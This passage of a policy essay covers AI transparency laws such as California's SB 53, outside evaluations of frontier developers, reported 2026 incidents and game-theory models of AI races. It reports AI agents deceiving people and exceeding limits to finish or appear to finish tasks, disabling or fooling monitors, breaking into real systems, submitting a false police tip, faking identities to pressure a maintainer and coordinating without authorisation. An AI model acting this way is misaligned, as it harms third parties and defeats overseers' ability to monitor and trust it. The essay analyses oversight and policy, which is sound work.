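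Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. To address the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

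These scores have large limitations. They cover only written promises and do not reflect how good a promise is. Scoring also took judgement, and SaferAI's own people helped design the criteria. A company could reasonably object that a young industry will always look bad beside nuclear power. The paper's comparison of the companies with one another is a good answer to this. A company that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So a good deal of the typical company's shortfall comes from not making promises that at least one competitor has already made.

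The grading also found that some companies had weakened their promises when they revised their frameworks, often without a clear explanation. SB 53's 30-day rule should help, because a company now has to publish its reasons. But the law may also give companies' lawyers a motive to keep frameworks vague, since a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty. For example, one company might promise to halt a release if a model passes a certain test for biological weapons, while another promises to "consider" further measures. If both release the same dangerous model, only the first has clearly violated its framework. As the paper notes, it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

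Companies also score poorly on what they disclose. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the index adopted harder indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models and are affected by them after release. SB 53 does little about these gaps, since the reports it requires cover catastrophic risk and a few basic facts about the model.

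### What is still missing on internal deployment

SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to someone outside the company. A developer can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing a report on it. The developer must still send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only officials who need the information may see these summaries. They are exempt from the public records law, and the yearly report to the legislature covers incidents but not internal use.

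*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts a company should disclose, so a developer could comply with a few paragraphs of reassurance. The paper focuses mainly on models that do privileged work, whether or not customers can also use them. Such work includes AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's computing systems. If something had gone wrong with one of these models, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data.

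The paper proposes four kinds of disclosure. On capabilities, a company would report the model's scores on tests relevant to automating AI research, its relation to models already on sale, and the share of the company's internal computing it uses. On usage, the company would report which tasks the model does, whether the model typically works for minutes or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. On safety measures, it would explain how it monitors the model and whether it has tried to make the model fool those monitors. On governance, it would list forbidden uses, roughly how many employees have access, and its plans in case the model behaves in a worrying way.

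Several of these disclosures are numbers, which are more useful than a statement that humans oversee the models, since any company can write that. If a company reports that experts review 80% of changes to its training process, and a year later reports 30%, an official with no technical training can see the drop and ask why. The paper suggests updating test scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

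Companies have some good reasons to resist disclosure. Revealing how much of their computing goes to internal work could expose their strategy and push rivals to speed up. Describing how they monitor a model could help people, and possibly the model itself, evade the monitoring. The paper argues that public summaries and confidential reports would address most of these concerns, but would not remove a company's fear that regulators will dislike what they read. That fear may be the biggest obstacle, because it gives companies with the least human oversight the strongest reason not to disclose how little they have.

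### "Trust but verify"

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the theory behind the law. Frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The aim is to resolve the evidence dilemma by having companies produce the evidence that later rules will need. The guide's lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California report that first recommended this approach, so this is a sympathetic account.

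SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Officials can review incident reports, hear from whistleblowers and sue over misleading statements. But the law gives no agency the power to test models or routinely inspect company records. To verify a company's claims, the state mostly has to wait for the company or one of its employees to provide information.

Critics object more fundamentally that companies are writing the standards by which the state will judge them. The SaferAI grades support this objection. Many frameworks use the phrase "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If every company measured risk this way, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

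Defenders of flexible rules reply that nobody in 2025 knew how to write much better ones. If California had written a list of tests into law, the tests might have been outdated within a year, and companies might have put their effort into passing them. When each company writes its own framework, officials can compare a dozen approaches and later make the best ones compulsory. SaferAI's 54% figure gives this argument some support, because it shows that useful practices already exist but are scattered among the companies.

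The law's first year only partly supports this reply. California did learn from events, and its government now wants fixed standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), new recommendations would have the state set baseline rules, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. In the same announcement, Newsom accused President Trump of letting "the fox" guard the henhouse by leaving regulation to the companies. The law Newsom signed in 2025 arguably also leaves much of the regulation to them.

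However, the evidence that changed minds seems to have come mostly from incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily, so California might have learned about them without SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs to go beyond the law, with stronger arrangements for testing models and fuller information about serious incidents.

There is still no good evidence that any of these laws has changed how a developer handles safety. The New York law does not take effect until January 2027, the Illinois law is a few months old, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Researchers could grade the same 12 frameworks again to see whether companies now promise more, but that would not show whether their practices have changed. California's first official summary of incidents will also provide little evidence. If it is almost empty, the most likely explanation is that the legal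 definition did not cover what happened in 2026.

### Auditors inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would add substantial verification by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Under the White House accord, by contrast, companies hire their own auditors, who may worry about losing a client if they are too critical.

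The bill would also fill several of the gaps in SB 53:

- It would extend incident reporting to cases like those of summer 2026. Companies would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger.
- A developer would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- The definition of a large developer would depend on spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a company with a powerful model and no revenue could no longer slip through.
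- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by a writer on AI, adds that it would lower the computing threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, and treat AI that builds its own successors as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. (A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and limit the pace of AI development.)

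An evaluator who works inside a company can see what its published reports omit, such as a test that the company ran but didn't report. But California would need to find people who understand frontier models well enough to question the staff who build them, and most such people already work for the developers or hope to. An evaluator who spends years in the same office may also come to share the company's view of what is normal. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In the autumn of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the implementation of two newly signed laws that should help, one creating a framework for independent verification bodies and the other a public register of AI auditors.

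Congress could still stop the bill from taking effect. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some of their duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This option works only if Congress or a federal agency writes such standards. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would again decide for themselves what to disclose.

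## Does outside scrutiny find and reduce dangers at AI companies?

Most scrutiny of frontier developers has depended on the companies' goodwill or on individual employees. Companies have given evaluators access on negotiated terms and disclosed incidents that SB 53 probably did not require them to report. Some employees have spoken out with little legal protection. Outsiders have learned a lot this way, but cases in which a company then became safer are harder to find.

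### Could a company's own AI agents go rogue?

In early 2026 METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. It published its first Frontier Risk Report in May. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings, which concern "rogue deployments". These are AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

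METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking, or kept it running once the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence on motive came from incidents that companies had reported privately to METR. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

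A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its safeguards by acting as a misbehaving model might, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. This result overstates the danger because the monitors could not read the researcher's notes, whereas the most advanced models write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where a monitor can see it. METR judged that monitors with access to the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

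This reassurance depends partly on the companies' word. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of METR's Ajeya Cotra, all four companies said their models did not use designs that would let them think in a form humans cannot read. METR had to ask such questions through a questionnaire, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

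### A dispute over one number

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. The worry is that AI could help build its successors faster than anyone can make them safe.

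In a spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

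In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

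METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it would have left most readers thinking the threshold was further off than the company believed.

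Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a deeper investigation that METR was carrying out at the same time. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

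The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

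The main evidence available to readers is a benchmark index that has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The published evidence alone therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than METR's, and readers have to take the rest on trust.

There are reasons both to trust METR and to limit that trust. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organisation accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. It also depends on them for access, and it acknowledged in November that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's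 work. More seriously, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so nobody outside can say whether the company had something to hide.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved, however. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could edit the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company made no redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the missing information.

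### What Anthropic did about it

On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met it, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had written the day before that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

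METR's work may have prompted the announcement. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, so its lawyers had their own reasons to be frank. Either way, the public learned in November about something Anthropic had privately considered plausible in August.

Meeting the threshold has not visibly slowed Anthropic down. Yang Liang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that the company had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's original share prospectus as a commitment to host evaluators but to slow down only if the whole industry does.

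METR's readers reacted more strongly than Anthropic did. AP (2026) reported the estimate to a general audience. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project now all expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire staff of human AI researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows.

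A smaller exercise at OpenAI led to a more concrete result. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and found vulnerabilities in it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. These faults were probably easier to act on because they were narrow and technical. An engineer can fix a monitor without disrupting the company much, whereas Anthropic could have responded fully to METR's estimate only by changing how fast it develops AI.

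### When tests reached the real world

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

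Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, rather than blaming the misconfiguration alone, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Other companies had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both companies confirmed the incidents. One company's disclosure may have led the others to check their own records, but the timing could also be a coincidence, since all of them were running such tests.

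In October Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It announced the suspension ten weeks after disclosing the first break-ins.

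In one of those cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and apparently misled nobody, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Stricter reporting deadlines might not have helped. California's 15-day deadline runs only from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its models closely can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

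Outside evaluators can cause such incidents too. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators want realistic tests because a model may behave differently in an obvious simulation, but realistic tests can do real damage. Cutting off internet access makes the tests safer but perhaps less informative.

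These accounts come largely from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is an exception because outsiders investigated it. METR reports that two of its staff and one from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents used a shared message board, without authorisation, to coordinate during an attack that lasted several days. Such an investigation lets outsiders compare the company's explanation with someone else's.

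### Staff who speak out

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

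Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised, and both could be partly true. Evaluators need frank conversations with staff because lawyers review official answers first, but a company can reasonably worry that its secrets will leak in them. Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, other employees may now be more guarded with evaluators. That would matter a good deal to METR, which relied on staff interviews for its assessment of Anthropic.

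The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 would probably not have covered a conversation with METR, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Other employees resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led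 the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

A resignation shows the public how worried an insider is, but it gives a regulator little to investigate unless the person also describes what went wrong. It also leaves the company with one fewer critic. In October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many did, evaluators would have fewer people inside who could tell them where to look.

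### Which disclosures changed anything?

The cases of 2026 differ in whether a company changed its practices, and in how likely it is that outside scrutiny was the reason.

| What came out | What the company did | Was outside scrutiny the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Holes in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Says it patched those affecting live systems | Yes, outside testers found them |
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Suspended internet access in internal evaluations | Unclear, as Anthropic announced the problem and the remedy together |
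| Faster AI research at Anthropic | Declared its threshold met and considered a policy change | Possibly, though the share sale was another reason |
| The possibility of small rogue deployments at four companies | No known change that followed directly | Mainly informed readers |
| Resignations and dismissals | OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls | Mainly informed readers |

The first two cases are the best evidence that scrutiny reduces danger, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. No one outside OpenAI has confirmed its patches. Anthropic might have cut off internet access even if it had kept the incidents secret, since it had an obvious interest in not hacking third parties. None of the changes restricted what a company could build or how quickly.

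Information that changes nothing at first may later help officials argue for rules they could not otherwise justify, as with the Toxics Release Inventory. The incidents of 2026 seem to have had this effect in California, where the governor now wants stricter rules.

### Risk reports or safety cases?

Much of this scrutiny depends on what kind of document a company has to write. Kokotajlo and Ball asked for safety cases, in which a company argues that its model is safe enough. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that companies should instead publish the evidence for and against danger, without having to reach a verdict. That evidence would include past incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks the company cannot rule out.

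The argument rests on the prediction that developers who cannot make a good safety case will probably release their models anyway, so their staff will come under pressure to write a bad one. People who have to argue that a model is safe are also less likely to look for signs that it isn't. Checking whether a company has followed its own safety policy doesn't solve the problem, because the policies are weak and vague.

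Critics of this view say that developers should have to prove their models are safe, and that evidence is likely to be sparse, partly because companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. Under a safety-case rule, a company without enough evidence has failed to show that its model is safe and should stop. If the rule only requires a risk report, readers may see no compelling evidence of danger and let the company carry on. Redwood Research's author agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to stop them. The author would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

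The choice between a safety case and a risk report depends largely on whether anyone can block a release. A regulator with that power could reject an unconvincing safety case, but no American state regulator has it. Until one does, a risk report is probably more useful because it gives outsiders facts to work with.

Anthropic's August report is some evidence that the approach works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading by a security blogger, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. A company writing a safety case would have had little reason to dwell on that gap. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind after reading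 this one, because it contained alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to reveal. His view is conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst facts.

But changing the format does not remove the temptation to reassure. The same report contained the "not yet by a factor of 2" statement, and it took a reader of the private version to show what was missing. Redwood Research's author expected this problem and proposed that independent reviewers read the unredacted report and comment publicly on both the risks and the redactions. METR has done part of this since 2025, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) later reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed both the February version and a revision Anthropic sent three weeks later, and expected the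 public version to change to match the revision.

### How much should companies be allowed to hide?

The AI Futures Project would end most of this secrecy. Under its proposal, which Planned Obsolescence discusses, outsiders could read a company's training code, run their own experiments and pursue questions they had not thought to ask beforehand. They could check directly whether the company was following the rules, and rivals' researchers could object in real time. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that governments or armies rely on.

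If this idea were adopted, companies would lose most of the value of their research, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra finds the idea attractive but expects the world will have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors.

Auditors can see secrets without publishing them. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company well, but few people can then challenge the auditor's reasoning, which can make the assessment worse.

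An author at Redwood Research suggests limiting what companies can redact. Each company would publish a redaction policy in advance that allowed it to withhold only important intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information. It would also flag any redaction that made the risk harder to judge. This would work for a trade secret with no bearing on safety, such as a cheaper way to train a model. It would work much less well for AI research that speeds itself up, because the secret is often also the evidence of danger.

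Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in capabilities in early 2026. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributes the jump to human research, not to help from AI. It calls its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advance are sensitive. Publishing those details would have let outsiders check whether AI was already accelerating research, but might also have shown rivals how to make the same advance.

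## Can more information make an AI race more dangerous?

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly out of concern that it could help rivals move faster. A company has an interest in believing this because it can then justify secrecy as good for the public. But independent researchers have had the same worry since at least 2013. They have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when giving competitors more information makes a race more dangerous.

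Four formal models cover most of the disagreement. In each, researchers assume what competitors want and know, then calculate what self-interested competitors would do, rather than measuring a real race. Their results conflict because they make different assumptions, which can be compared with what is known about AI companies.

### Knowing that a rival is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

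Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Ability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

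| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, the teams are bitter enemies but ability matters a good deal. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra one-point risk of disaster. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety.

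If each team knows its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, and a team with a capability of 0.5 would accept a 75% chance of disaster if it won. But the stronger team always wins. The winner's capability averages 1.33, so its average safety level is 0.67 and the chance of disaster is 33%.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on how close its rival is. With a lead of 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2, because otherwise the rival could gain by taking more risk to overtake it. It chooses complete safety only when its lead is at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The average risk is 42%, so public knowledge is the most dangerous arrangement here.

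In the bottom row, where cutting corners matters more than ability, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above one third, because even the strongest team's advantage is too small for it to take more care. When capabilities are public, a team that is well ahead knows it and can take more care. The middle row shows that lower enmity alone does not cause this reversal.

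The safest column, in which teams don't know their own capabilities, is no longer a realistic option. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were in that position because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly and track how quickly they improve. The remaining choice is between private and public knowledge. Which is safer depends on e and μ, and nobody has measured either for AI companies. An enmity of 1 is also an extreme assumption, because it means a company's leaders would consider a competitor's safe success as bad as dying in a disaster.

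The teams in this race also choose only once, and they cannot watch what a rival does, respond to it or reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree not to race.

### How much does luck matter?

In that race, the team with the higher score wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also matters. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better performance is more likely to win but can still lose. The leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

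Public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly decides the race. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when m, which sets how much a lead matters, rises above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time.

Publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the states are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard can see that taking risks is pointless, but states that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. Cutting corners helps less when luck plays a larger part, so two states that know they are equally capable become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because they cannot tell whether they are in a close race.

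Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans, who had thought they were behind, went on to build more than 1,000. By contrast, the Americans learned that they were close behind in space when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and President Eisenhower sped up a space programme he had let drift. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

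These cases fit the theory only loosely. The missile race was about how many weapons each side built, whereas the theory is about cutting corners on the safety of a new technology. The Americans were also misled by a boast, and the model does not let states lie, although they can be ignorant. More published claims would have helped the Americans only if they could have checked them, so the missile case supports verification more than publicity.

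Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed that money and effort would reliably produce a bomb. Secrecy and haste increased. If AI follows this pattern, publishing information about capabilities may help early in the race and do harm near the end.

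In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought that transformative AI was decades away, which would put the race at an early stage. AI has advanced much faster than those experts expected. If AI now speeds up its own development, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, a small lead could grow into a large one. That would make the race more decisive and so weaken the case for letting rivals know exactly how close they are.

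In one extension of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. Races between democracies are then safer, but a democracy facing a reckless autocratic rival lowers its own safety in response. Public pressure for caution in one country may therefore achieve less than its supporters hope if the rival country faces no such pressure.

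### Watching a rival keep to the pace

A real AI race lasts for years, and companies can respond to one another throughout. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms in such a race that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. The paper was prompted by calls from AI leaders in September 2026 to slow down.

Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from zero to a maximum and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the maximum speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk each year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger. Pacing here means that both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research.

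A firm can have a selfish reason to pace its development if its rival will do the same until it catches the firm racing. That threat depends on the rival's ability to detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until it deploys its new model. A firm that cheats can race for that long before its rival notices, and the rival never makes up the lost ground.

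Their Proposition 4 sets out how long a lag pacing can survive. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. If the yearly hazard is the same however far the leader gets ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at every lag.
- If it lies between that figure and (1 − g)α, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag.
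- If it is (1 − g)α or more, pacing survives any lag.

Suppose, using invented figures, that α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and firms discount future profits at r = 0.15 a year. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 15%.

| Yearly hazard of racing | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 10% | About 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

With these figures, permanent pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)), or ten times a firm's current yearly profit. At a 6% hazard, a firm that cheats and is caught at once can expect 9.1 times its yearly profit, so it does better to keep pacing. If it can hide its cheating for a year, cheating is worth about 10 times its yearly profit, the same as pacing. If it can hide for two years, cheating is worth 10.9 times and pacing collapses. At a 10% hazard, cheating is more likely to end in disaster, so a firm needs a much longer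 head start for cheating to be worthwhile.

Hidden progress is therefore dangerous in itself, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in companies could shorten the delay before it is known. This would help only if the information reached the rival company. California's SB 53 requires companies to send summaries of internal risk to state officials, but these would not reassure a competitor unless the officials passed something on. An evaluator could confirm to the competitor that a company had kept to an agreed speed, without revealing its methods.

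Transparency has no effect in the top row of the table, where firms think a disaster is unlikely and race even when they can see what their rivals are doing. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible but not guaranteed, because a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best to race too.

Two of the model's assumptions favor pacing. The model assumes that there are only two firms and that both know exactly how much capability safety research can handle. In practice, experts disagree about this limit, and a company can persuade itself that it is still within it. The model also leaves out any danger from AI that a company has not yet deployed, which was the subject of METR's work on rogue deployments.

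### Does a safety warning spur rivals on?

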